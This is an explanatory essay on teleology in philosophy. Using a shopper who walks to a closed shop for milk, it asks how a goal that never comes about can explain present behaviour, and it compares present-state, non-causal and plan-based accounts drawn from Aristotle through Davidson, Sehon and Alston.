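# Can a future goal act on present behaviour? Teleology, backward causation and plans as present states

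## The question, and why it is hard

People and other animals often act for the sake of future outcomes, some of which never arrive. A teleological explanation accounts for a behaviour by its purpose. According to von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word "teleology" in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that deals with the ends or purposes of things. People gave such explanations, and worried about them, long before the word existed. If the end comes after the behaviour, it is not obvious how it can help explain why the behaviour happened.

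Suppose a woman finds one evening that she has run out of milk. She walks to the corner shop, but it is closed, and she goes home without any. If asked why she went out, she will say "to get milk", and she will be right even though she failed. There was milk in the shop, but her goal was to have milk in her own kitchen that evening, which was not the case when she set off and never became so. What, then, did that goal contribute to her walking to the shop?

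### The outcome and its representation

Four terms need fixed meanings before the question can be answered. A goal is the outcome that a behaviour is for, whether or not it ever comes about. In this case, the goal is to have milk in the kitchen. A representation is a present state of a system that stands for something else, such as an outcome that has not happened. A shopping list is a representation, and so, on most accounts, is whatever happens in the woman's brain when she thinks of the milk. A prediction is a present representation of what will happen, or of what would happen if someone acted in a certain way. She had at least two predictions, that the shop would be open and that she would come home with milk if she went, and both were false. A plan is a present representation of steps meant to bring about a goal, and it guides what the agent does. Her plan was to put on her coat, go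 to the shop, buy milk and return home.

People can predict an outcome without having it as a goal. If it was raining, she probably predicted that she would get wet, but she did not go out in order to get wet. Her predictions were false, but a goal can't be true or false, only achieved or not. Her plan failed because a prediction behind it was wrong, not because it was foolish.

The most important distinction is between an outcome that may occur later and the agent's present representation of it. People use "her goal" for both. Milk in the kitchen would have come after the walk, if at all, but her thought of it was already there at seven o'clock. Von Glasersfeld blames much of the quarrel over teleology on confusing the two, and he draws a separate diagram for each. In the first, something in the distant future brings about a present change. In the second, a person has learned from experience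 that jogging improves health, and a present representation of that link sets the person jogging today. He thinks the first has no place in science but sees no scientific reason to object to the second. His other example is a prisoner who plots an escape with some vision of life outside. The stress on past experience suits the jogger better than the prisoner, who may never have escaped before and has to build a plan from other experiences.

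This distinction does not commit anyone to a theory. One can accept that the woman had a present representation of the milk and still deny that it fully explains her behaviour.

An outcome can also occur without being anybody's goal. In *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle describes a man collecting subscriptions for a feast who goes somewhere on another errand and happens to get his money there. He would have gone for the money had he known, but because he didn't, Aristotle says he went "by chance". The journey led to the money, but getting the money was not its purpose. Together with the case of the woman, whose goal was not achieved, this example shows that what makes something the goal of a piece of behaviour cannot simply be that it happens afterwards.

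### Final and efficient causes

Aristotle also supplied the terms in which philosophers first argued about this. He counted four kinds of cause: the matter a thing consists of, its form, the source of a change, and the end, or goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* suggests treating a cause in his sense as a type of explanation, an answer to the question "why?". That makes the list less odd to modern readers, who are unlikely to call bronze the cause of a statue.

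Two of Aristotle's four causes matter here. For him, the efficient cause is the source from which a change begins. In modern use it is what brings an event about, which is what nearly everyone now means by "cause". The final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens. Aristotle gives an example of both when he says that hard work causes fitness and fitness causes hard work. The work brings about the fitness, so it is the efficient cause, and the fitness is what the work is for, so it is the final cause. He adds that the two are not causes in the same way. Without this distinction, both would be efficient causes, and a man's fitness in June would make him train in March, which would in turn make him fit in June.

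Nothing in the passage requires Aristotle to believe that. When he explains how animals move, in *On the Motion of Animals*, every step he describes is in the present. The creature wants to drink, perceives or imagines that this is drink, and drinks. Desire is the immediate cause of the movement, and it arises after perception, imagination or thought. In the *Physics* he also remarks that it makes no difference whether one calls the end the good or the apparent good. The difference may not matter for classifying causes, but a good can only be apparent to somebody, and how things appear to a person is a present state of that person. Aristotle mentions the distinction only in passing, but later writers would argue over it.

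Final causes became controversial mostly because they were used to explain things outside human life. Aristotle thought that nature too works for ends, though without deliberating. Front teeth come up sharp, for tearing food, and back teeth broad, for grinding it. An opponent may reply that teeth grow as they do through material processes and just happen to be useful, as rain falls because vapour cools and just happens to feed the corn. Aristotle answers that the arrangement is regular, and that calling a regular connection a coincidence leaves it unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts this as a defence of final causes, not a proof, and stresses that such explanations involve no one's beliefs or desires. Von Glasersfeld finds in the opponent's position the main components of natural selection, namely accidental variation, fit with the environment and the elimination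 of the unfit.

In the seventeenth century several founders of modern philosophy excluded final causes from the study of nature. Francis Bacon argued in *Novum Organum* (1620) that the human mind ought to accept the most general principles of nature as it finds them, but cannot stop there. It looks for something further behind them and falls back on the idea closest to hand, purpose, which relates "to the nature of man rather than to the nature of the universe". Later in the book he writes that the final cause corrupts the sciences more than it advances them, except those concerned with human action.

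*The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) quotes a passage in which Thomas Hobbes ridicules the scholastic doctrine that heavy bodies sink because they endeavour to be below. Hobbes objects that this treats stones as if they had desires, or could make out where they would end up, as a man can. The ridicule depends on people having this ability. When Hobbes explains how people walk and speak in *Leviathan* (1651), he says that every voluntary motion depends on a "precedent thought" of where to, which way and what, so the thought of the destination comes before the movement.

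Bacon and Hobbes therefore still accepted human purposes. Bacon complains that people read themselves into nature, and Hobbes that stones have no minds, but neither argument is about time. The complaint about time is explicit in two twentieth-century philosophers whom von Glasersfeld quotes. Ernest Nagel reported that critics of teleology equate it with the belief that future events help to bring themselves about, a belief he called a species of superstition. Bertrand Russell split "why?" into a question about what purpose an event served and a question about which earlier circumstances caused it. He thought experience had shown that only the second leads to scientific knowledge. Bacon's and Hobbes's objections don't apply to the walk to the shop, but an objection based on the order of events, if it is sound, applies to the walk as much as to the stone.

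### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes down to three claims, each of which most people would accept if they met it on its own:

1. Goals explain behaviour.
2. What explains behaviour causes it.
3. Causes do not come after their effects.

"Cause" here means efficient cause. By the first claim, milk in the kitchen explains the walk, and by the second, it causes the walk. But the milk could only have been in the kitchen after the walk, so by the third claim it did not cause the walk. Any two of the claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so we must reject or reinterpret one of them.

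The first claim has everyday practice behind it, and some observation of animals. Von Glasersfeld repeats a point of Gerd Sommerhoff's: once a rat has mastered a maze and found the food, an experimenter can flood the maze and the rat will swim to the food box. Swimming and running are quite different sequences of muscular movement. What they share is the food box at the end, and an observer who recorded only the movements would miss it. (The observation does not reveal what, inside the rat, accounts for this.)

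The second claim is more abstract but hard to reject. An explanation of why the woman went out should identify something that made a difference to whether she went out, and making a difference to an event seems very much like causing it. The third claim matches how people ordinarily look for causes. Anyone who wants to know why the milk has gone sour asks what happened to it beforehand. An exception would be an effect that comes before its cause. Philosophers call this backward causation, and they disagree about whether it is possible.

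When the shop is closed, the milk never reaches the kitchen, so there is no later event that could have caused the shopper's behaviour. In a recent preprint, *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama still list how future states can cause current events among the puzzles that goal-directed systems raise. They also insist that a teleological explanation must leave room for error, which means it must also work for shoppers who come home without milk.

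One solution is to drop the first claim. Behaviourist psychologists, who wanted a science of behaviour without minds or purposes, came close to doing so. B. F. Skinner's slogan that consequences shape and maintain behaviour seems to put the cause after its effect, but von Glasersfeld points out that it only makes sense if the consequences are those that similar behaviour had in the past. On that reading, the woman walks to the shop because earlier walks there ended with milk, and tonight's milk is not part of the explanation.

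Most of the argument, however, is among people who want to keep the first claim in some form, and they divide into four positions.

On the present-state view, only present states of the agent and its surroundings produce its behaviour, and these states include the agent's plans and predictions. People who hold this view keep the second and third claims and reinterpret the first. They take "the goal explains the walk" as short for "the woman's representation of the goal explains the walk".

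On another view, teleological explanation is valid without being causal in the ordinary way, and the claim to give up is the second.

Others hold that the future acts on the present through agents, who foresee an outcome and behave accordingly. Anyone who holds this view must either reject the third claim or stretch the word "cause" to cover foreseen outcomes.

The last position is the variational reading of plans. On this reading, the start and the goal together determine the behaviour, much as two end points determine a physical path under a principle such as least action. This reinterprets the second claim, because an end point can help determine a path without being an earlier event that causes it.

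Some of these positions are closer than others. Someone who thinks teleological explanation is not causal can agree with the present-state view about every event in the woman's brain between seven o'clock and the locked door. They would disagree over whether a complete list of those events answers the question of what she went out for. Two other positions require more. The view that the future acts through agents needs a sense in which an outcome that has not happened can act. If the goal instead fixes behaviour as an end point fixes a path, it must do so even on evenings when the shop is closed.

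## The view that plans are present states

On the present-state view, the woman's desire for milk, her predictions, her plan and the state of her surroundings caused her to walk to the shop, and nothing later in the evening did. An undated entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, gives a blunt version of the view. It calls teleology the fallacy of reasoning as if a future event could cause an earlier one, and accepts the word only for things that happen because somebody intended them beforehand. This brief version does not explain how an intention produces behaviour, how it lasts from one day to the next, or what makes it an intention to get milk in particular.

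### Guidance by possible futures

In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) develop this view for psychology. They call the representation of possible futures "prospection" and hold that it guides behaviour through present representations. Each represents what would follow from an act and how good or bad that would be. The simplest form is a conditional, "if X, then Y". The woman might have had several of these: if she goes to the shop, she will have milk for the morning; if she asks next door, she will have milk but owe a favour; if she stays in, she will drink her coffee black. She compares them and gets up, all before she reaches for her coat, and Seligman and colleagues state explicitly that this involves no backward causation. When the walk fails, she learns that the shop shuts early on Mondays, which changes the representations she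 will use next time.

Seligman and colleagues argue against behaviourism. In 1923 the experimenter Karl Lashley, then a behaviourist, wrote that a properly scientific account of behaviour "would not reveal an influence of the future on the present". They don't dispute this, but object that behaviourists mistook an animal's expectation of a future event for such an influence, and so rejected a present state of the animal along with the future cause.

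Lashley's own experiments with rats were a problem for the behaviourists. After the rats had learned to turn left for food in a T-shaped maze, surgery on the motor cortex made it impossible for them to turn left. If they had learned only a movement, they should have walked to the junction and stopped. Instead they turned 270 degrees to the right, which left them facing the same way as a quarter turn to the left, even when they had to roll or drag paralysed limbs to do it. Like the rats that swam through Sommerhoff's flooded maze, they used different movements to reach the same destination.

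In 1968 Robert Rescorla found something similar in conditioning, where an animal learns to respond to a signal, such as a tone, that comes before a shock. The animals did not learn to respond to the tone if shocks were just as likely without it, however often the two had occurred together. They were sensitive to whether the tone made a shock more likely. Seligman and colleagues read this sensitivity as an expectation of the form "if tone, then shock".

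These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that training teaches a rat only a movement or a bare association, but weaker evidence for prospection as a whole. A rat that takes the long way round must have an internal state that specifies where the food is, but it need not have compared and rated several futures. Rats that have not been overtrained sometimes look back and forth at the junction. They may be comparing routes, but the head movements alone don't show that they are.

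The dispute over avoidance learning bears more directly on time. Experimenters sound a tone and give a shock five seconds later, and the animal can escape by jumping over a barrier. It soon learns to jump when it hears the tone and gets no more shocks. The goal in this case is for something not to happen. Behaviourists argued that a shock that never came could not contribute to the learning. They said that the tone had become frightening because it had earlier been paired with shock, and that jumping was rewarded because it stopped the tone. Their opponents said that the animal expected a shock if it stayed and none if it jumped. Seligman and colleagues favour the expectation account, but both accounts are compatible with the present-state view, because fear and expectation are both states that the animal is in while the tone is sounding.

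People certainly have many such representations. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) cite data of their own indicating that people think about the future two or three times as much as about the past. In *Pragmatic Prospection*, Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen (2016) argue that people do this to guide their actions, first imagining what they want to happen and then mapping out how to bring it about. The frequency alone would not show that these thoughts guide anything, since someone who daydreams about winning the lottery is also thinking about the future.

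Behaviour guided by prospection still has past causes, though the contrast in Seligman and colleagues' title could suggest otherwise. They call the past a resource from which people extract information. The woman's belief that the shop would be open, for example, came from her experience of other evenings. Seligman and colleagues add that people can represent possibilities that have never occurred, and that these representations often determine what they do. This accounts for von Glasersfeld's prisoner, who has no earlier escape to draw on.

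### Reasons that cause and plans that last

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had made a similar claim about reasons in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He argued that the reason for which a person acts consists of two mental states, a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The woman wanted to do something that would get milk into the kitchen, and she believed that walking to the shop would do that. Her desire and belief show what appealed to her about the walk, and Davidson claimed that they also caused it. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Davidson thought that causation best explains the difference, and non-causal accounts still have to explain it in another way.

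Davidson held that a desire can set off an action, even if it is a standing condition and not an event, because the onset of the desire is an event. The woman began to want milk when she picked up the carton and found it empty, before she went out. On this account, the milk in the kitchen figures in the explanation only as part of what she wanted and believed.

Beliefs and desires may be enough for a trip to the corner shop, but many things people do take days or years. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, points out that nobody can act directly at a distance in time. A person can intend something for next year, but she can bring it about only through the effects of what she does now or through further acts when the time comes.

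Michael Bratman's account of planning, which Ferrero summarises, explains how people manage this. For Bratman, a plan is a commitment that settles what the person is to do later. Suppose that on Wednesday the woman decides to make pancakes for friends on Saturday morning. That settles the matter, so she need not weigh it up again each day. The plan is only partial, because she has not yet decided when to buy the milk, but it guides and limits her later decisions. She looks for a time to go to the shop, and she turns down an invitation from her sister for the same morning. She tends to keep the plan unless something gives her reason to reconsider.

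Unlike a plan, a prediction would not settle what to do. She might predict on Wednesday that she will oversleep on Saturday, and this would give her a reason to set an alarm.

Bratman's account also shows how a decision on Wednesday can produce behaviour on Saturday without acting directly across the days between. The plan, a memory of it, or a note on the fridge has to be there on Saturday morning. LessWrong's formula, that the intention existed in the past, is too loose, because an intention that had left no trace by Saturday could not get anyone out of bed. Plans are also stable only up to a point. A woman who no longer cares about pancakes by Saturday may drop her plan, as one would expect if a plan has to survive in order to work.

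### A thermostat and a planner

Machines made it easier to see how a present state could direct behaviour towards an end. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could get there.

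Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because it was defined in ways that implied a cause later than its effect. They thought people were right to reject such causes but wrong to reject purpose along with them. They used "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining difference between the system's present state and its goal is used to correct what it does. They declined to discuss final causes and said that purpose in their sense was independent of causality, so they did not explicitly defend the present-state view, but the mechanism they described is one of its clearest illustrations.

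A room at 12 °C has a 4,000 W heater and a thermostat set to 20 °C. It is 5 °C outside, and the room loses 200 W for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. If the heater never switched off, the room would warm to 25 °C, where it would lose the full 4,000 W. With a window open, the room loses 400 W per degree, so it would reach that loss at only 15 °C.

| | Window closed | Window open |
|---|---|---|
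| Heat loss per degree of difference | 200 W | 400 W |
| Heat loss at 12 °C | 1.4 kW | 2.8 kW |
| Heat left over to warm the room at 12 °C | 2.6 kW | 1.2 kW |
| Highest temperature the heater could maintain | 25 °C | 15 °C |
| Where the room ends up | about 20 °C | 15 °C |
| Heater at 12 °C | on | on |

With the window closed, the room reaches 20 °C and the thermostat then switches the heater off and on, running it about three-quarters of the time. With the window open, the heater runs all night and the room never gets past 15 °C. But when the room is at 12 °C, the heater is on in both cases, because the thermostat is comparing the same reading of 12 with the same setting of 20. Whether the room will ever reach 20 °C makes no difference to what the heater does at that moment.

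Unlike this thermostat, a planner also runs a model to predict what would follow. Suppose a more elaborate controller has readings of the outdoor temperature and the window, the power of the heater, and the rule for heat loss. At 12 °C with the window open, it calculates that the heater alone will get the room to 15 °C, and that closing the window first would allow it to reach 20 °C. If it has a motor on the window, it closes the window. Its behaviour at 12 °C therefore does depend on the window. The controller calculated the figure of 15 °C from present readings, though someone watching might say that the disappointing temperature later in the night had made it act. If the window sensor sticks at "closed", the controller will calculate that the room can reach 25 °C, leave the window open, and run the heater all night in a room that gets no warmer than 15 °C.

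Some feedback is more complex than the thermostat's. Rosenblueth and colleagues divided feedback into predictive and non-predictive kinds. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. The cat's forecast is less than a plan because it concerns only what the mouse will do. A planner works out what would follow from the different things it could do. The stone-thrower comes closer to planning because she must foresee the result of her own throw.

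Rosenblueth and colleagues also write that purposeful behaviour requires "signals from the goal". In their examples, the "goal" is usually an object that is already present, such as a mouse or a light, so the signals don't come from the future. In this report, "goal" means the outcome. The cat's goal in this sense is to have caught the mouse, and no signal comes from that outcome. Similarly, the thermometer measures the air at its present temperature, 12 °C.

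### Failed and impossible goals

The best-known argument for the present-state view uses the case of the shopper who comes home without milk. An event that never happens cannot cause anything, so something else must have caused her walk, and her desire, beliefs and plan all existed at the time. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a patient with damage to the cerebellum tries to drink from a glass of water, but his hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears his mouth, and the water spills before he can drink it.

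Impossible goals strengthen the argument. Hobbes spent more than twenty years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the area of a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that no one can do this with a ruler and compass, so no later success could have caused Hobbes's attempts. Seligman and colleagues speak of representations of "possible future states", but a goal need only seem possible to the person pursuing it.

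At the end of the 1950s, the philosopher Israel Scheffler used the problem of failure against the cybernetic account itself and related attempts to define goals by patterns of behaviour alone. Tugby (2024) explains in *The property of goal-directedness* that, on such accounts, a system has an outcome as its goal if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and compensates for disturbances on the way. A falcon hunting in a field does both. But if a system seldom or never reaches its goal, there is no such pattern to observe, so it is hard to say which goal it had.

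Scheffler's example is a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The fact that it would chase a mouse if one appeared is not enough to make catching a mouse its goal, because it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it is not crouching there for cream. Tugby adds an opposite case, in which the cat is waiting for a mouse but would not catch one if it came out, because its owner would hold out some salmon and the cat would lose interest in the mouse.

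The room with the open window illustrates the same problem. At 18 °C it loses 5.2 kW, more than the heater supplies, so it cools. At 12 °C it warms. It settles at 15 °C from either side and returns there if disturbed. The behavioural definition would make 15 °C its goal, but the thermostat is set to 20 °C. Bedau makes the general point in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the definition would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. He also shows that it includes systems that have no goal. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl from any side, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Requiring more than one restoring force does not help. Gravity and magnetism both restore a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it, but Bedau thinks it is no more goal-directed than any other pendulum.

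A defender of the present-state view can say that the thermostat has a separate part, its setting, which represents a temperature the room may never reach, and that the marble has no such part. Likewise, the cat is waiting for a mouse if it has a representation of catching one. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how very simple systems could literally represent anything. Perhaps a dial's position is a representation only in a thin sense, or perhaps we say that thermostats have goals only for convenience. The objection hardly weakens the view as applied to people, since nobody doubts that the shopper was thinking of milk, but it does make the view less secure for an amoeba than for her.

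The argument from failure also does not rule out that a later event contributes when a plan succeeds. Suppose that the next evening the shop is open and she comes home with milk. The argument shows that walks of this kind can occur without her getting milk, but not that getting it contributed nothing to this walk. Similarly, the fact that a fire started without lightning on Monday does not show that lightning had no part in a fire on Tuesday.

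To cover the successful evening, the argument also needs the premise that two walks have the same kind of cause if they are alike in every respect until she reaches the shop door. This is reasonable, because she had the same desire, beliefs and plan on both evenings, and if they were enough to get her out of the house on Monday, they were enough on Tuesday. The milk is therefore not needed as a cause of Tuesday's walk, though this does not show that it could not be one. Anyone who still believes it is a cause ought to say what difference it makes. For instance, people with the same beliefs about the shop might set out more often on evenings when it will turn out to be open. Without some such difference, the milk explains nothing about her behaviour that her present states do not already explain.

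### Whether a present state has content by itself

A more difficult objection is that the content of a present state depends on the past. According to the present-state view, a representation of milk helped to produce the woman's walk. But if one could freeze her brain at seven o'clock and examine every cell, nothing in the cells would identify their state as a representation of milk. That state represents milk, it seems, because she has drunk milk, bought it and learned the word for it. If so, an instantaneous state has no content by itself, and the representation is not wholly present.

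This objection can draw on a criticism of neuroscience in Potter and Mitchell's *Beyond Mechanism* (2025). They think neuroscientists look for the causes of behaviour too narrowly, in the neurons active at the time. Whether a neuron fires depends on the signals that reach it and on the strength and arrangement of its connections, which evolution and learning have shaped over a long period. In their view, the meaning of a pattern of activity lies in the whole network of connections. They conclude that an animal's past experience is itself one of the main causes of what it does, and they cite Davidson for the kind of event-based account they find inadequate.

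They rely on a distinction that the philosopher Fred Dretske drew in 1988 between triggering and structuring causes. A triggering cause makes a process happen now, and a structuring cause explains why it is that process rather than another. When a driver starts a car, turning the key is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is how someone wired the car, which is why turning the key starts the engine instead of sounding the horn.

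Potter and Mitchell say that the causal power lies in the animal's current possession of a goal state, so a final cause need not involve a future state acting backward in time. They disagree with the simplest version of the present-state view only about the past.

Dretske's distinction also suggests the reply that what fixes a state's content is different from what triggers behaviour now. Suppose that the makers of a thermostat adjusted it so that the heater switches off at 20 °C when the dial is at 20. Later someone knocks the thermostat and bends a metal strip inside, and the heater then switches off at 17 °C with the dial still at 20. That setting still stands for 20 °C because of how the makers adjusted the thermostat, which is why its owner calls it faulty. But the present shape of the strip is enough to explain why the heater switches off at 17 °C.

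Experiments on mice support the same division. Researchers can produce some behaviours by using light to switch on particular neurons, and the mouse's past is the same whether the light is on or off. Potter and Mitchell answer that the light works only in a brain already organised to respond that way. They are right, but that organisation is present when the light comes on, and past experience affects what the mouse does now through the connections that experience left in its brain.

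The reply succeeds completely on the order of time. Even if the content of the woman's plan depends on every carton of milk she has ever opened, she opened them all before the walk, and the milk she failed to get still had no effect. The reply also works for the production of behaviour, with two adjustments. First, "present" has to cover a short stretch of time, because some neurons respond to how often signals arrive, and signals have no rate at a single instant. Second, the view should not be taken to mean that present states settle exactly what comes next, since Potter and Mitchell stress that signalling in the brain is noisy. Two people who were exactly alike now, in the same surroundings, would then have the same chances of getting up and going to the shop, however different their pasts had been.

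But if that is so, the content of the plan seems to play no causal role. The bent strip would have switched the heater off at 17 °C whatever the dial stood for, and the woman's neurons might likewise have sent her to the shop whatever they represented. This matters because the present-state view interprets the claim that goals explain behaviour as a claim about representations of goals. If it makes no difference what the representation stands for, it is not clear why an explanation of her trip should mention milk.

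Potter and Mitchell offer part of an answer. The neurons further along respond to overall patterns and ignore many details, so many different states of her brain would have led to the same walk. "She wanted milk" picks out what those states have in common, which a list of the neurons that fired does not. So the explanation should be about patterns, but a pattern doesn't by itself stand for anything. They appeal to learning to explain what it stands for. Thinking of milk now leads her towards the shop because she found milk there before, and that experience shaped the connection. So what her states stood for helps explain why she is organised in such a way that an empty carton sends her out. A defender of the present-state view has to accept that this explanation depends on the past. Present states produce the walk, but explaining why they amount to a plan for getting milk requires saying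 how she came to have them.

Explaining the prisoner's escape plan requires one more step, because no earlier escape could have given the plan its content. His past dealings with walls, ropes and guards fix what his thoughts of them stand for, and he combines those thoughts in a new way in his cell.

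## The view that goals explain without acting from the future

On the present-state view, milk helps explain the woman's walk only as something she was thinking about. Other philosophers read "she went to get milk" as a statement about what the walk was for, but deny that anything later in the evening affected the walk. In *Teleology* (2024), Tugby thinks the worry about backward causation rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything, so a statement about what the knife is for must at least partly concern what it can do now. Tugby admits that this leaves hard questions about goals. The capacity to cut is easy to find in a sharp blade, but it is much less clear what makes a walk, while it is going on, a walk to get milk.

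### Facts about what leads to what

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor proposed an answer in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He defined a teleological explanation as one in which a behaviour occurs because the situation makes it necessary for the goal.

Suppose a rabbit runs from a fox that is ten metres away and getting closer. The fox will catch the rabbit if it stays put. Running is therefore required for the rabbit to stay alive, and on Taylor's formula that is why it runs. When the rabbit sets off, it is already true that the fox will catch it unless it runs. This fact concerns the future only in the way a glass's fragility does, since a glass can be fragile today and never break. It would still be true if the rabbit ran, tripped and died.

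"Required" is a little strong, because the rabbit might have saved itself by diving into some brambles. The American philosopher Larry Wright revised the formula in the 1970s. On his version, a behaviour is for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. One of Tugby's examples fits this. Donkeys sometimes curl back the top lip and look as though they are laughing. This tends to expose an organ that senses pheromones in the air, and donkeys do it because it has that tendency. It also tends to amuse people, but donkeys don't do it because of that, so amusing people is not the goal.

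Wright's "because" needs a mechanism. In the donkey's case the mechanism is presumably natural selection: donkeys that curled their lips picked up scents that others missed, and passed on the habit. In other cases it could be learning or a person's reasoning. The formula has the advantage of covering all of these. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, argues that definitions in terms of evolutionary history are too narrow, and builds his own definition along the lines that Taylor and Wright suggested.

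Jonathan Bennett, who based his account of goals on Taylor's, wanted a theory that would apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and in some weaker form to animals that have no beliefs or desires. He therefore placed the theory of belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. This reverses the order of the present-state view, which uses representations to explain what it is to have a goal.

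Both formulas have trouble with cases where the agent is mistaken. When the rabbit runs from a cardboard fox, running is not required for staying alive, yet the rabbit is surely running to escape. Taylor's formula also fails for the woman, since walking to a closed shop was not required for getting milk and could not have got her any. Wright's formula handles her case better, because walks to that shop do tend to end with milk, even if this one didn't. But it fails for Hobbes, since nothing he did had any tendency to square the circle.

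The natural way to repair the formulas is to say that the rabbit runs because it takes the situation to require running, and that Hobbes drew his figures because he thought they would work. The repaired formulas cover every case, but only by replacing the fact with a present representation. They therefore no longer compete with the present-state view, at least for creatures that can be wrong about what leads to what.

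### Purposes that do not reduce to causes

George Wilson and Scott Sehon make a stronger claim, that no account of causes, however complete, can replace an explanation by purpose. According to *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, Wilson seems at first to offer a simple analysis, on which a person does something intentionally if and only if she does it in order to achieve something. The notes observe that Davidson could accept this as an early stage of his own theory. He would then analyse "in order to" as causation, of the right sort, by a desire and a belief. Wilson denies that anyone can carry out this second step.

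So both sides believe in purposes. Davidson made causalism the standard position, and Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, defines it as the thesis that explanations of intentional action are both causal and teleological. Wilson and Sehon accept only that these explanations are teleological. For them, "to get milk" describes the goal toward which the woman was directing her behaviour, not what caused it.

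In *Teleological Realism* (2005), Sehon gives a general argument that everyday explanations of behaviour are not causal. According to Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Sehon reasons that if they were causal, everyday psychology would reduce to physical science, which he holds it does not. Stoutland agrees that there is no such reduction but rejects the first premise, because he thinks many everyday explanations are causal in a different sense from those of physics. If he is right, they can be causal without being reducible.

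A better argument comes from cases in which a desire accidentally causes the thing desired. *An Action-Plan Interpretation of Purposive Explanations of Actions* (Alston, 1986) repeats an example from Roderick Chisholm. A man wants to inherit a fortune and believes he will do so if he kills his uncle. The thought agitates him so much that he drives badly and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire and belief caused the killing, but he did not kill his uncle in order to inherit. Causalists reply that the desire and belief must cause the act "in the right way", but they have struggled to say what that way is without mentioning purposes again.

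Davidson's own challenge was to explain what makes it true that someone acted for one reason and not another. Suppose the woman went out wanting milk and also wanting to get away from her son's trumpet practice. Either desire would have made sense of the walk, but she went only for the milk. Davidson's answer is that her desire for milk caused the walk and her desire for quiet did not.

Sehon looks for the difference in what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If there had been milk in the fridge, the woman would have stayed at home and put up with the trumpet. If her son had been out, she would still have gone to the shop. If the shop had been shut and she had known that the petrol station sold milk, she would have walked on to it, whereas someone who only wanted quiet could have sat on the nearest bench.

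This is a good test, and it also gives the right result for the nephew. Behaviour with a purpose adjusts to changes that affect the purpose, while an accident doesn't. If the uncle had been walking down a different street, a man who was driving in order to kill him would have turned into it, but the nephew would not have.

The test is less reliable when one reason stands in reserve. Suppose the trumpet was about to become so loud that by ten past seven it would have driven her out of the house in any case. Then it is false that she would have stayed in if there had been milk, although milk was still what she went for. Sehon could answer that she would have left later, without her shopping bag, and perhaps in the other direction. That seems right, but it takes some idea of what she was after to know which of these details matter. (Davidson's side gains little from this, since reserve causes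 make the same trouble for anyone who defines causation by what would have happened otherwise.)

A more serious difficulty is that something must make it true that she would have stayed at home. What she would have done seems to depend on the state she was in, including what she wanted and how strongly. A causalist will say that this dependence is all he meant by calling the desire a cause.

Sehon can still treat the test as evidence for her purpose and the purpose itself as a basic fact that nothing further makes true. This position is consistent, but it leaves something unexplained, as he seems to accept. Stoutland reports him as saying that the success of everyday psychology in explaining what people do is a mystery, because everyday psychology does not reduce to physical science. Sehon has explained how to find out which reason a person acted on, but Davidson asked what makes it the case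 that she acted on that reason. A causalist could also use any answer Sehon has to that question.

### Purpose as part of what is going on now

Alston tried to find a middle position. His example is a man who opens the refrigerator in order to get some beer. On the usual causal reading, "in order to get some beer" cites a desire and a belief that came before the action and led to it. Alston thinks this makes the explanation sound like a case history. Someone who says he is opening a window to get some fresh air seems to be telling us what he is up to, rather than how he came to be doing it.

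Alston also rejects what he calls "radically non-causal" readings. On one reading, an explanation by purpose shows that the action was reasonable from the agent's point of view, and on another it shows what the agent took himself to be doing. Alston grants that both are worth knowing. But the man could have been doing countless other things at that moment, and an explanation by purpose is meant to help explain why he was doing this one.

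He himself proposes that the explanation describes part of the plan now guiding the action. The man's plan includes a goal (a bottle in his hand), a step towards it (the door open), and movements for that step (grasp the handle and pull). While he acts, he compares what is happening with the plan. If the handle sticks, he tries something else, and if the door swings open by itself, he stops pulling, because pulling was in the plan only to get the door open. He may also believe that opening the door will move some air, but nothing he does depends on whether the air moves, so moving it is not part of his plan.

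Alston's best counterexample to the usual reading is a man who changes his mind. The man goes to the refrigerator for tonic water to put in his gin. With his hand on the door, he decides he would rather have a beer, and he keeps pulling. From then on he is opening the door to get a beer, though the desire for tonic brought him there. Alston also imagines someone whose plans occasionally arise without any desire leading up to them. If such a plan is guiding this person's hand, he is still opening the refrigerator to get a beer.

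Alston answers "yes and no" to the question of whether explanations by purpose are causal. They presuppose that a plan is in use and is helping to produce the behaviour, because otherwise they couldn't explain why a person does one thing rather than another. But they don't refer to that causal process or explain how it works. He compares them to saying that a word processor is making a space in order to insert a paragraph. This describes the structure of the running program and assumes that something in the hardware is carrying it out. Alston doesn't mind if people still call his account causal.

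The beer and tonic water examples show that the desire that started an action need not be the one that explains it. They are consistent with the present-state view, because a plan in use is a present state. Alston's account may even be the better version of that view, because it explains why the woman is still going for milk when she is halfway down the road.

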